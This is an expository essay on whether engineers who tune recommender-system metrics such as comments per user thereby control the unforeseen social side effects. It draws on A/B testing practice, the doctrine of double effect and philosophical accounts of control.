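# Whether optimizing a target metric gives control over its unforeseen side effects

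## What engineers do when they optimize a metric

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person from far more than that person could look at. Social media companies use recommenders to fill their feeds, video services to suggest films, and online shops to suggest purchases. The engineers who run a large recommender choose a number they can measure across all users, such as comments per user, minutes watched or revenue, and adjust the software until that number rises. They seldom judge individual items. They have become very good at raising the number, but their adjustments have also had social effects that nobody at the companies forecast. People disagree about whether controlling the number gives engineers control over those effects, partly because they disagree about how platforms work and what "control" means.

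### How a feed gets its order

Social media platforms build a feed in stages. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces these stages through the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025. One stage gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and another scores each one. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old or that the user has already seen, and a final stage adds advertisements. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compared five large platforms and found that all five select candidate posts, rank them and then assemble the feed.

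To rank posts, a platform first uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or otherwise respond to each candidate post. X's default model in the 2025 code produces fifteen such probabilities. The estimates are based on records of past behaviour. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 guide published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the method as asking how similar users responded to similar posts. Whether a post is true or good for the reader affects these predictions only to the extent that it changes what people do.

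The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a company counts only likes and comments. Post A has a 0.10 chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 0.01 chance of getting a comment. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment. With a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on comments, the scores are:

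- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20
- Post B: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.03) = 0.34

So B goes on top. If an engineer cuts the comment weight to 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A moves to the top, even though the posts and the predictions about the user are the same. The two posts tie at a comment weight of 3. If the predictions are accurate and a thousand users like this one see only the top post, they leave about 30 comments and 40 likes with B on top, and about 10 comments and 100 likes with A on top. The higher comment weight therefore produces about 20 more comments and 60 fewer likes.

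Working systems use the same form with more terms. Meta (2023), which owns Facebook and Instagram, published the formula for Explore, Instagram's page of suggested posts. It adds the weighted chances of a click and a like and subtracts the weighted chance that the user will ask to see less of such content. Facebook's feed has used a similar sum, with its own points for each reaction. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, from setting the weights, which is the company's judgment about how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 X, then Twitter, gave a reply 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.

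Such changes are easy to make. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all thirty ranking weights default to zero, because X loads the real values from outside the code while the system runs, and can load different values for different groups of users. But a post's score does not measure how many people will see it. In 2023, Twitter was multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that year, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, that the reach of those posts might grow by more or less than that, because reach depends on how users respond and on how the software responds to them in turn.

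Companies mostly care about likes and comments as a means to something else, usually revenue or users who keep coming back. But as Narayanan explains, such goals are little help in picking a post for one user at one moment, because nobody can trace the long-term result back to that single choice. Engagement, meaning the user's moment-to-moment actions, can guide each choice, so engineers use it as a proxy, though they know it is imperfect. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, based on a workshop with staff of seven platforms, that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and that most platforms give substantial weight to some measure of quality. Predicted engagement nevertheless remains the core. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) still describe feeds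 as largely choosing items they predict will bring views, clicks and watch time. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes a "relevance score" that combines many predictions and determines the order of posts.

"The company maximizes comments" can therefore mean several things, of which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four. Comments might be a goal for the whole company or for a team. A team might try to raise them over six to twelve months, compared with users who received none of its new features. The company might use them to decide whether to launch a single feature, or include the predicted probability of a comment in the ranking formula. A *target metric* is the number that engineers tune a system to raise. In the invented example, it is comments per user per day, which the company counts after the fact. The 0.03 chance of a comment on post B is only an input to the score.

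### How engineers find out whether a change worked

An engineer who raises the comment weight expects more comments, but the predictions may be wrong, or users may tire of the posts that now lead their feeds, so companies run A/B tests. An A/B test splits some users at random into two groups. The test group gets the changed system and the control group keeps the old one. Suppose each group has a million users, and over two weeks the control group averages 0.50 comments per user per day and the test group 0.52. Because the assignment is random, the ranking is the only systematic difference between the groups. If users' daily averages have a standard deviation of 2, chance would seldom produce a gap wider than about 0.006 between groups of this size. The gap of 0.02 is therefore good evidence that the new weights raised comments, by 4 percent, even if the engineer doesn't know why.

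*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a gathering of experts from fifteen online platforms, estimates that a platform with over ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Software can also do much of the searching for better settings. Instagram's Explore has hundreds of adjustable parameters, and one method Meta describes for setting them is Bayesian optimization, which tries out settings on live users and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Engineers supply the list of parameters, the metric to raise, and limits on how far certain other metrics may fall. The search does not take any other effects into account.

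Testing changes this way is an effective way to raise a metric, but it measures only the side effects that the company logs. If the company logs only comments, likes and minutes, the results will not show whether the new comments were friendly, or what their writers did after putting down their phones. Some companies log more. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues already used surveys about individual posts. Broader attitudes are harder to measure. The same workshop concluded that ranking changes seldom shift measures of well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. There may be no effect, or the effect may be too small or too slow for the test.

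Typical experiments last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, while the outcomes that companies care about unfold over quarters or years, so analysts extrapolate. The experts Sigerson's team consulted were fairly relaxed about this because they thought an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months 95 percent of the time. This is real evidence, but it covers only outcomes the company was already tracking, and two months is not long for a social change. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), however, standard tests typically capture users' direct, short-term responses and miss how users and the software later react to each other.

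Even a longer A/B test with a fuller log would miss some effects, because it measures only the difference between groups. Suppose publishers notice that posts with many comments reach more people, and start to write more provocative posts. Those posts appear in the feeds of both the test group and the control group, so the publishers' new habits may add nothing to the measured difference. Narayanan argues that A/B tests of any length fail to measure harms to institutions such as journalism or democracy, because those harms also affect the control group and people who have never opened the app.

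### From the metric to its side effects

A *side effect* is any effect of raising the target metric other than the rise itself and the goals for which the company chose the metric. If the company in the example wants comments because people who comment come back more often, neither the extra comments nor the return visits are side effects. The side effects include the lost likes, which the log records, and the publishers' change of style, which the test may miss entirely. Side effects can be good or bad, large or trivial. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying possible side effect. Its simulated and experimental news rankings moved readers towards more extreme articles when they combined personalization with a reward for active engagement.

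With these terms in place, there is a short argument that engineers control such effects:

1. Engineers control the target metric.
2. Raising the target metric causes the side effect.
3. Whoever controls a cause controls its effects.
4. Therefore, engineers control the side effect.

The logged rise from 0.50 to 0.52 doesn't affect anyone by itself, but the posts that now appear first in people's feeds may affect them a good deal. In the argument, "raising the target metric" must therefore include the changes engineers make to the ranking to raise the metric, and the first premise must mean that engineers control whether and how those changes happen. Read this way, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

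The first two premises are factual claims that could hold for one platform and side effect but fail for another. The tests described above are the obvious evidence for the first. The second needs separate evidence for each side effect, which those tests often cannot provide. The third, the *transfer premise*, is the most open to objection. It is a general claim about control that would apply equally to a farmer who opens a sluice or a central bank that sets an interest rate.

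None of the premises requires the engineer to know about an effect. If the argument succeeds, it therefore covers effects that nobody expected, and an engineer might control a shift in a country's politics without knowing it was happening. One could take that as a discovery about how much power engineers have, or as a sign that something in the premises is wrong.

People who have studied recommendation algorithms closely disagree about how much control engineers have over their effects. Narayanan thinks they have "very little", because they are trying to steer an extraordinarily complex system with only a few knobs. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy criticize a similar picture in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that it suits technology companies to portray their algorithms as huge systems that they can barely control or understand, because the companies can then take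 credit for what people like and avoid responsibility for harm. They call this picture inaccurate and hold that the people who design and build feeds are responsible for what the feeds do. The two positions are closer than they look, because Narayanan also thinks the algorithms are simple to understand, but he doubts that understanding and adjusting them gives anyone control over the social results.

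If engineers control the side effects of what they optimize, then a small number of employees at private companies hold power over public debate, and legislators who want a different outcome know whom to give orders to. If engineers do not control these effects, such orders may achieve little, and possibly nobody is in charge of the effects. The answer also affects blame, since people commonly excuse others for what they could not control. Although the question is unsettled, the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, such as those to elections and public health, and to take steps to reduce them. As Bekavac and Mayer note, the law explicitly lists the design of recommender systems as a source of such risks. A duty to reduce a risk makes sense only if the company can do something about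 it, though perhaps something short of control.

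## Intended, foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseen effects

A company that did not intend an effect of its software may still have expected it. In the invented example, the engineer who raises the comment weight knows beforehand that users will leave fewer likes, but she may have no idea that publishers will start to write more provocative posts. Whether that difference affects her control is hard to discuss without separate words for what people aim at, what they expect and what they ought to have expected:

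- An *intended effect* is one the agent aims at, for its own sake or as a means to something else.
- A *foreseen effect* is one the agent expects but does not aim at.
- An *unforeseen effect* is one the agent did not expect at the time of acting.
- A *foreseeable effect* is one that a reasonable person in the agent's position would have expected, whether or not the agent did.

An unforeseen effect can therefore be foreseeable, which is usually what people mean when they complain that somebody should have known. In the example, the engineer intends the extra comments and foresees the lost likes. The publishers' new style is unforeseen, and people could argue about whether it was foreseeable.

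### Some hard cases

People sometimes intend things they would rather avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a dentist who apologetically probes a patient's mouth and asks where it hurts. She intends the pain because it shows her which tooth to treat. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), offers a test: a person intends an effect if the action would at least partly fail without it.

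By the same test, a person can be certain of an effect without intending it. Duff discusses a man so keen to leave London that he boards the first plane out, knowing that it is bound for Manchester, a city he dislikes. An English judge, Lord Bridge, had written that such a man clearly intends to travel to Manchester. Duff disagrees, because the man would still have got what he wanted if the plane had landed at Luton instead. A person can also welcome an effect without intending it. In an example from *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (Rozeboom, 2015), an employee asks for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She may be glad that the request will distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, but that isn't why she asks.

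Effects become less foreseeable further along a chain of events, and there is no obvious point at which they become unforeseeable. Alicke and Rose, in *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, imagine that Sally tells Martha she saw Martha's boyfriend kissing his old girlfriend. Martha becomes depressed, neglects her schoolwork, ends up on academic probation, takes drugs and forgets to feed her goldfish. Any reasonable person would expect Martha to be upset. It is less clear that they would expect trouble at school, and nobody would expect her to forget the goldfish. Foreseeability also depends on what counts as the agent's "position". If Sally knows that Martha has been depressed before, she has reason to expect more of these effects. A platform with a research department and years of test results can foresee more than its users can, and probably more than any one of its engineers.

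The word "unforeseen" is ambiguous when applied to an organization. Suppose a researcher at the company writes a memo predicting that publishers will turn provocative, and the manager who approves the new weights never reads it. The researcher foresaw the effect but the manager did not, so there is no clear answer to whether "the company" foresaw it. It is better to say who expected what, and when. Facebook's internal warnings about its ranking raise this problem.

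### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known theory of why the line between intended and foreseen harm matters. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

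Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 applies to an action that a person foresees will have both a good effect and a bad one. The action is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.

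The usual illustration involves two bomber pilots. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* gives the philosopher Michael Bratman's version. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorize the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant. He knows that he will also destroy the school next door and kill the children in it, but after much worry he has concluded that the military gain outweighs this. Both pilots know that the children will die, and both raids weaken the enemy equally. Terror Bomber violates the second and third conditions because the deaths are his means of winning, while Strategic Bomber violates neither, so his raid may be permissible.

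The doctrine of double effect does not excuse every harm that a person foresees without intending. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor relieves a patient's kidney-stone pain by giving him enough morphine to kill him. She could not defend this by saying that she merely foresaw his death. The good has to be worth the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to look for a less harmful way to achieve it. Michael Walzer has argued that they must also accept some extra risk or burden themselves to reduce the harm. A platform that foresaw serious damage and went ahead could not defend itself under this doctrine just by saying that it never aimed to cause the damage.

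Critics doubt that the distinction between means and side effects is clear enough for the doctrine of double effect to rely on it. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over, so one could say that he doesn't intend their deaths either. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is so close to the means that separating them seems absurd. They have not agreed on a solution, although Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that Bratman's account of intention can distinguish means from side effects well enough for the doctrine to survive.

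Even a clear line between intended and foreseen effects would not help with the publishers' provocative posts if the engineer did not foresee them. Mangan's conditions concern effects that a person foresees. Someone who does not expect a harm cannot weigh it against the good or look for ways to reduce it. She trivially satisfies the condition against intending the harm, but we cannot judge from this whether she acted well.

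The doctrine is also about what people may do, which is different from what they control. Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber seem to have the same control over whether the children die, because each knows what his bombs will do and could turn back. If their raids differ morally, something other than control must explain the difference. So a company that proves it did not intend an effect has not shown that the effect was outside its control.

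Some philosophers think the distinction between intended and foreseen harm has no moral importance. Helga Kuhse, quoted at length in Oakley and Cocking's *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction* (1994), argued that what matters is whether a person freely chooses a state of affairs that includes the harm over one that does not. Oakley and Cocking reply that even if people are equally responsible for the harms they intend and the harms they foresee, the acts might still differ morally. But Kuhse's argument depends on foresight as much as the doctrine she attacked does, because a person who does not know that a state of affairs includes a harm has not chosen that harm in her sense.

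### Whether intention spreads to expected effects

A person who intends something may also intend whatever she expects to come with it. Roderick Chisholm proposed a principle of this kind in 1970 and called it the diffusiveness of intention. According to Chisholm, if a rational man intends to bring about *p*, and believes that by doing so he will bring about *p* and *q* together, then he intends to bring about *p* and *q*. On this principle, a hunter who shoots at a stag, knowing that the shot will also kill the king, intends the death of the stag and the king.

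Boyle and Sullivan (1977) note in *The diffusiveness of intention principle* that Chisholm's claim is weaker than that of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. On Sidgwick's view, the hunter intends the king's death, whereas Chisholm did not conclude that the hunter intends the death by itself. Boyle and Sullivan reject even Chisholm's claim, using a counterexample in which an agent struggles against a consequence he foresees. For example, a man with a stammer might give a speech knowing that he will stammer, and fight it in every sentence. It would be strange to say that he intends to speak and stammer.

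Duff thinks Chisholm was half right. The hunter intends to kill the stag *despite* the king's death, but he does not intend to kill the stag *and* the king, which would suggest that he is after both. Duff adds that people can do something intentionally without intending it. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will leave marks. If nobody minds, it would be odd to say he marks the snow intentionally. If there was a reason to leave the snow untouched, he does mark it intentionally, and others can ask him to justify it. Similarly, an engineer who foresees the loss of likes may have to answer for it if there was a good reason to keep them, although losing them was never her purpose.

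Bratman took up a more difficult argument for the spread of intention, which he called the problem of the package deal. It starts from what looks like good decision-making. Strategic Bomber should not consider the plant on its own. He should compare a whole package, in which he destroys the plant and kills the children, with another in which the plant stands and the children live. Bratman thought that this takes only "a certain clear-headedness and intellectual honesty", since a person who notes each cost and then sets it aside may never add them up. But if Strategic Bomber chooses the package, it is hard to see how he avoids intending everything in it. Rozeboom presents the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true:

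- A fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of her action without intending it.
- If she considers the side effect while making up her mind and goes ahead, then, being fully rational, she decides to bring it about.
- Whatever a person decides to do, she intends to do.

Bratman argued that people do not intend everything they decide on, because an intention plays roles in reasoning and action that merely choosing a package does not. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, lists three of these roles. A person who intends something has to find a way to do it, cannot rationally adopt another plan that would prevent it, and usually tries to make it happen. All three apply to Terror Bomber's plan to kill the children. If he considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to give up either the movement or that plan. Strategic Bomber can order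 the movement and still bomb the plant. He also never has to work out how to kill the children, and if his bombs destroyed the plant but missed the school, he would have no reason to fly back.

Likewise, the engineer does not intend to lose likes. If a colleague found a formula that brought in the extra comments and lost no likes, the engineer could adopt it without giving up any part of her original plan.

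Philosophers who accept this result still disagree about what keeps side effects out of a person's intentions. Bratman proposed that people have standing policies, such as a policy against killing children, which block the corresponding intention. Peet objects that people can keep a policy while making exceptions to it, so the policy need not block the intention. Rozeboom points out that people with no relevant policy can also leave side effects out of their intentions. On his account, someone who is deliberating already has a provisional intention to act for a certain end if she decides to. Her decision puts that intention into effect, and it covers the action and its end but not everything she took into account. Peet treats intentions as comparative. A person can intend a harm rather than abandon his goal, without intending the harm rather than no harm.

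All of these views, including Chisholm's, are about effects that the agent expects. Chisholm's principle applies only if the hunter believes that the king will die, and the package that Strategic Bomber chooses contains only what the bomber has thought of. So none of these views implies that the engineer intends a change in publishers' style that never occurred to her. If she controls that change, it cannot be because she intends it. It remains an open question whether people can control something they are unaware of.

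### What people call intentional

Outside philosophy, people often call a side effect intentional if they disapprove of it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, showed this by randomly assigning 78 people in a Manhattan park to one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is nearly the same, but the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

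Of the people who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 percent of those who read about help said he did *not* help it intentionally. Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and does not care what happens to them. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent said the lieutenant put them in danger intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 70 percent said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated blame in the harm stories at an average of 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, and praise in the help stories at 1.4.

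These were small samples from one park, but the gaps are large, and the finding led the philosopher Alfred Mele to retract his view that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally. The finding does not show that people think the chairman *intended* the harm. According to Peet, most people in similar cases avoid saying so, even when they call the harm intentional. The results are also not direct evidence about unforeseen effects, because the chairman and the lieutenant both know what will happen. A platform's engineers are like the chairman only if somebody has told them about the harm.

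Disapproval can also influence judgments about what a person caused. Alicke and Rose describe an experiment about a man who is driving to see his dying mother and arrives too late. Some participants read that he had stopped to help the victims of a car accident, and others that he had stopped to sell drugs. When he stopped to sell drugs, participants blamed him more, and thought he played a larger causal role, if he would otherwise have arrived in time. When he stopped to help, whether he could have arrived in time made no difference. Alicke and Rose argue more generally that people who want to blame someone tend to exaggerate how much control that person had. This is a good reason not to use people's anger about a harm to judge whether engineers control it.

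### Why people fail to foresee effects

The sociologist Robert K. Merton asked in 1936 why purposeful actions so often have results that nobody expected. His article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", gives five causes:

- *Ignorance.* People may lack the knowledge they would need to predict the result, and getting it may take more time and effort than they can spare.
- *Error.* They may misjudge the situation, or assume that what worked before will work again.
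- *The "imperious immediacy of interest".* They may want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any others.
- *Basic values.* They may act because their values demand it, whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which produced wealth that in turn weakened the self-denial.
- *Self-defeating predictions.* A public forecast can change what people do. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organize, which slowed the trend he predicted.

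Several of these apply to optimizing a metric. An engineer who has increased comments ten times without trouble may assume that the eleventh time will also go well. An engineer with a quarterly goal for comments may think about little else. These failures also differ in how easily a person could have avoided them. The publishers' response was unforeseeable if nobody could have known what it would be, but it was foreseeable and merely unforeseen if the engineer was in a hurry and would have predicted it after an afternoon's thought. Merton's word "unanticipated" covers both cases. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen results must be bad.

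Later writers have often replaced Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended". The article on the subject at Econlib, an economics website, credits him with the first and most complete analysis of "unintended consequences". In a 2015 article, "Unintended but not unanticipated consequences", Frank de Zwart objected that treating the two words as synonyms hides the effects that people expect and allow without aiming at them. Strategic Bomber, for example, anticipates the children's deaths without intending them. Similarly, a company may accurately describe an effect of its ranking as an unintended consequence even if its staff had expected the effect for years.

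### Knowing that something will go wrong

A person can be almost sure that something will go wrong without knowing what. To take invented numbers, suppose a platform launches a thousand ranking changes in a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm that the company's tests cannot detect. The engineers can reasonably expect any single change to do no such harm, but they should expect about ten of the thousand to do some. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the changes is harmful is only about 1 in 23,000.

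Engineers in this position foresee that their changes will do some harm, but not which particular harms. Even under Chisholm's principle, they would intend to launch the changes and do some harm or other, but they would not intend a particular change in how publishers write. Their general knowledge still gives them a reason to measure more outcomes, run longer tests and make changes easy to reverse, but they can't use it to decide which change to cancel.

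People can also foresee an effect in general without foreseeing its details. An engineer might expect "more arguments in the comments" without expecting publishers to write in order to start them, or politicians to copy the publishers. So the same events can be foreseen under one description and unforeseen under another. Anyone who claims that a company "knew about the harm" has to specify which harm, and in how much detail the company knew about it.

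### When an unforeseen effect becomes a foreseen one

Knowledge also changes over time. In one of Peet's examples, a billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben starts pumping, then discovers a family inside. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he will lose his payment if he stops, so he carries on and the family dies. Ben doesn't foresee the deaths when he starts, but he does by the time he decides to continue. Rozeboom makes the related, more general point that someone who discovers a serious drawback after deciding to act may have good reason to reconsider.

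Now suppose that the platform raised its comment weight in January and nobody expected publishers to change their style. The following January, an analyst shows the engineers that publishers are writing more provocative posts because of the change. The engineers discuss it and leave the weight unchanged. The provocative posts of the first year remain an unforeseen effect of the increase, since what people learn later does not change what they expected earlier. Those of the second year are a foreseen effect of the decision to keep the weight.

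The engineers made a second choice when they left the weight alone, because they could have loaded a new one while the system was running and they considered doing so. This is true even though a recommender keeps running if nobody does anything, whereas Ben has to keep pumping. If the analyst's report had never reached anyone with the authority to change the weight, it would be much harder to say that anyone had chosen the second year's effects.

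A foreseen effect can later become an intended one. The engineers might discover that provocative posts bring in most of the extra comments, and keep the weight high so that publishers go on writing them. The plan would then partly fail if publishers stopped, so by Duff's test the provocation has become a means. The opposite change is harder to bring about, because publishers who have learned to write provocatively may continue, at least for a while, after the engineers stop aiming at such posts and restore the old weight.

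## What it takes to control an outcome

People cannot intend an effect that never occurs to them, but perhaps they can still control it. Philosophers have given several accounts of control, which disagree about unknown effects. To compare them, imagine that the engineer raises the comment weight and comments rise from 0.50 to 0.52 per user per day, as she hoped. The share of comments that are insults also rises, from 2% to 3%, so for every million users the number of insults goes from 10,000 to 15,600 a day. The company counts comments without sorting them into kinds. Users notice the insults they receive, but nobody knows that the total has risen. If the engineer restored the old weight, the total would fall again.

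### Making a difference

On the simplest account, a person controls an outcome if acting differently would have changed it. The engineer therefore controls the insults, even though she didn't foresee them, because there would have been 5,600 fewer a day per million users if she had left the weight alone. People use the word this way when they say the moon controls the tides, and anyone who uses it this way will find the transfer premise nearly obvious.

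Defining control as making a difference to an outcome counts too many things as control. Sally made a difference to whether Martha fed her goldfish, but she hardly controlled it. In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese discuss a clearer case, taken from Alfred Mele and Paul Moser. A nuclear reactor is about to explode, and Fred can stop it only by typing a ten-digit code that he doesn't know. He types the first ten digits he thinks of, and they happen to be right. His typing makes all the difference to whether the reactor explodes, but he had one chance in ten billion of guessing the code, and it would be odd to say that he controlled whether he guessed correctly. Looser definitions have the same problem. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tsvibt (2022) concedes that some of the definitions under discussion would imply that a message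 controls anyone who reads it and changes their beliefs.

The engineer clearly has *influence* over the insults, meaning that she makes a difference to them whether or not she knows it. The other accounts all require more than this.

### Feedback

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) argues that causing something is different from controlling it. Control requires *feedback*, which is information about the outcome that arrives in time for the controller to change what she does. Dennett contrasts ballistic trajectories with remote control. A rifleman causes a bullet to land where it does, but he can't correct its path if a gust of wind moves it after it leaves the barrel. A drone pilot can see her drone drift and steer it back. Dennett applies this distinction to free will. If causes don't automatically control their effects, the distant past can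 cause what people do today without controlling them.

A thermostat controls a room's temperature but only affects its humidity. It turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting, and warming the air lowers its relative humidity. But the thermostat has no humidity sensor, so it would keep heating in the same way even if the air became dry enough to crack the furniture.

The engineer is in the same position. She can see from her A/B test how her change affected the number of comments, and she would have withdrawn it if they had fallen. She could also withdraw it to reduce insults, but she has no information about them, so even a tenfold rise would not lead her to act unless it also showed up in the comment count. On Dennett's account, then, she causes the extra insults but does not control them.

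One might object that a good marksman controls where his bullets land, although he can't steer them in flight. A defender of the feedback account can reply that he corrected his aim after seeing where his earlier shots landed. But a gunner with an accurate table of ranges and wind speeds might hit a distant target with her first shot. If she controls where the shell lands, her knowledge of what will happen gives her the control that feedback gives the drone's pilot.

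### Reliable success

The marksman and the pilot can both repeat their success. Shepherd builds his account of control on this ability in *The Contours of Control*. On his account, an agent in control can repeat her success even when conditions change. As a contrast, he describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can intending to hit a home run, and hits one. Frankie's intention caused exactly what he intended, but he would almost certainly have missed if the ball had come in one mile an hour faster or an inch higher.

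Shepherd measures the control a person *possesses*, with respect to a certain intention, by her rate of success at carrying it out across a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances in which she has that intention and tries to act on it. The measure depends on how exact the success has to be. In Shepherd's example, Bill aims at the bullseye of a dartboard in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard. The measure also depends on which circumstances are included. A professional who throws well almost anywhere has more of what Shepherd calls *wide* control than an amateur who throws well only in his own pub with his own darts. Similarly, an engineer who can increase the number of comments in only one country has less wide control over comments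 than one who can increase it everywhere.

To *exercise* control on a particular occasion, a person must do something that matches her intention to some degree, falls within her normal range, and comes about in the way her successes normally do. The last condition excludes flukes, in which a person gets what she intended without controlling it. In an example that Shepherd takes from Donald Davidson, Jones shoots at a man and misses badly, but the noise startles a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death.

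By this measure, the engineer may have a great deal of control over comments. If 16 of 20 typical attempts to raise the number of comments by at least 1 percent succeed, her control to that standard is about 0.8. But she has no intention about insults for the result to match, so she exercises no control over them.

It is harder to say whether she *possesses* control over insults. Shepherd also lets us measure control relative to a goal, here by asking how often she would succeed if she tried to keep insults down. With the company's present log, she would be guessing. If she could first train software to recognize insults, she might do well. Shepherd says that we have to fix an agent's powers in some principled way before measuring her control, and that tools can increase those powers. So the answer depends on whether we count a tool that she could build but hasn't built as part of her powers.

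The account has an awkward consequence for people who foresee the side effects of their actions. Strategic Bomber knows the children will die but does not intend their deaths, so on this account he exercises no more control over the deaths than the engineer does over the insults, even though he could turn back. Shepherd could answer that the bomber still possesses control over whether the children die, because he would succeed if he tried to spare them.

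### Guidance control and the ability to prevent an outcome

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most detailed account of control over the consequences of actions. Their example in *Responsibility for Consequences* (1998) is the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that ran aground. The captain was presumably responsible for how he steered, but people mostly wanted to know whether he was responsible for the oil slick.

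One traditional view is that people are responsible only for what they could have prevented. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, attribute it to Peter van Inwagen and argue against it with a case they call Assassin. Sam decides, for his own bad reasons, to murder the mayor. His friend Jack likes the plan but worries that Sam will lose his nerve, so he has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that can make him go through with it. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering, so Jack never uses the device. Sam could not have prevented the mayor's death, because Jack would have used the device if Sam had wavered. But Sam acted without Jack's intervention, and he seems as responsible as any other murderer.

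Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control that usually go together. Sam lacks *regulative control*, which includes the ability to bring about a different outcome, but has *guidance control*, which depends on how the outcome actually came about.

Their other case, Missile, shows that guidance control takes more than contributing to an outcome. Elizabeth has fired a missile at Washington, D.C. Joan can't stop it from hitting the city, but she uses a weapon to push it towards a less populated area. Joan may be responsible for which part of the city the missile hits, but she is not responsible for the fact that it hits Washington. Fischer and Ravizza use this case against Robert Heinaman, who held that people are responsible for a state of affairs if they knowingly and intentionally do something that helps to explain it. They argue that Joan's shot helps to explain the bombing of the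 city just as Sam's shot helps to explain the mayor's death.

Sam and Joan both face an outcome they cannot prevent, so a theory has to find some other difference between them. Fischer and Ravizza test the sequence of events in two stages:

1. *From the person to the act.* There must be some possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, operates, the person has a reason to act differently, and she does so for that reason.
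2. *From the act to the outcome.* If she had acted in that different way, the outcome would not have happened, assuming that the same type of process was at work and that nothing which stayed idle in reality stepped in to cause it.

They add that the person must not have brought about the outcome solely because she believed that it was inevitable.

The assumption in the second stage separates the two cases. Jack's device stayed idle, so we keep it idle when we imagine Sam putting his gun away. The mayor then lives, so Sam's sequence passes the test. Elizabeth's missile was in the air, so we keep it in the air when we imagine Joan doing nothing. It then hits Washington, so Joan's sequence fails.

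The engineer also has guidance control over the increase in insults, because she would have left the weight alone if a test had shown that raising it cost the company money, and the insults would then not have increased. She would still have this control if a program had been set to raise the weight in case she didn't, since the program would be in the same position as Jack's device. But if users were going to send the same number of insults anyway, and the ranking only moved them from one discussion to another, she would be like Joan, with control over where the insults appeared but not over how many there were.

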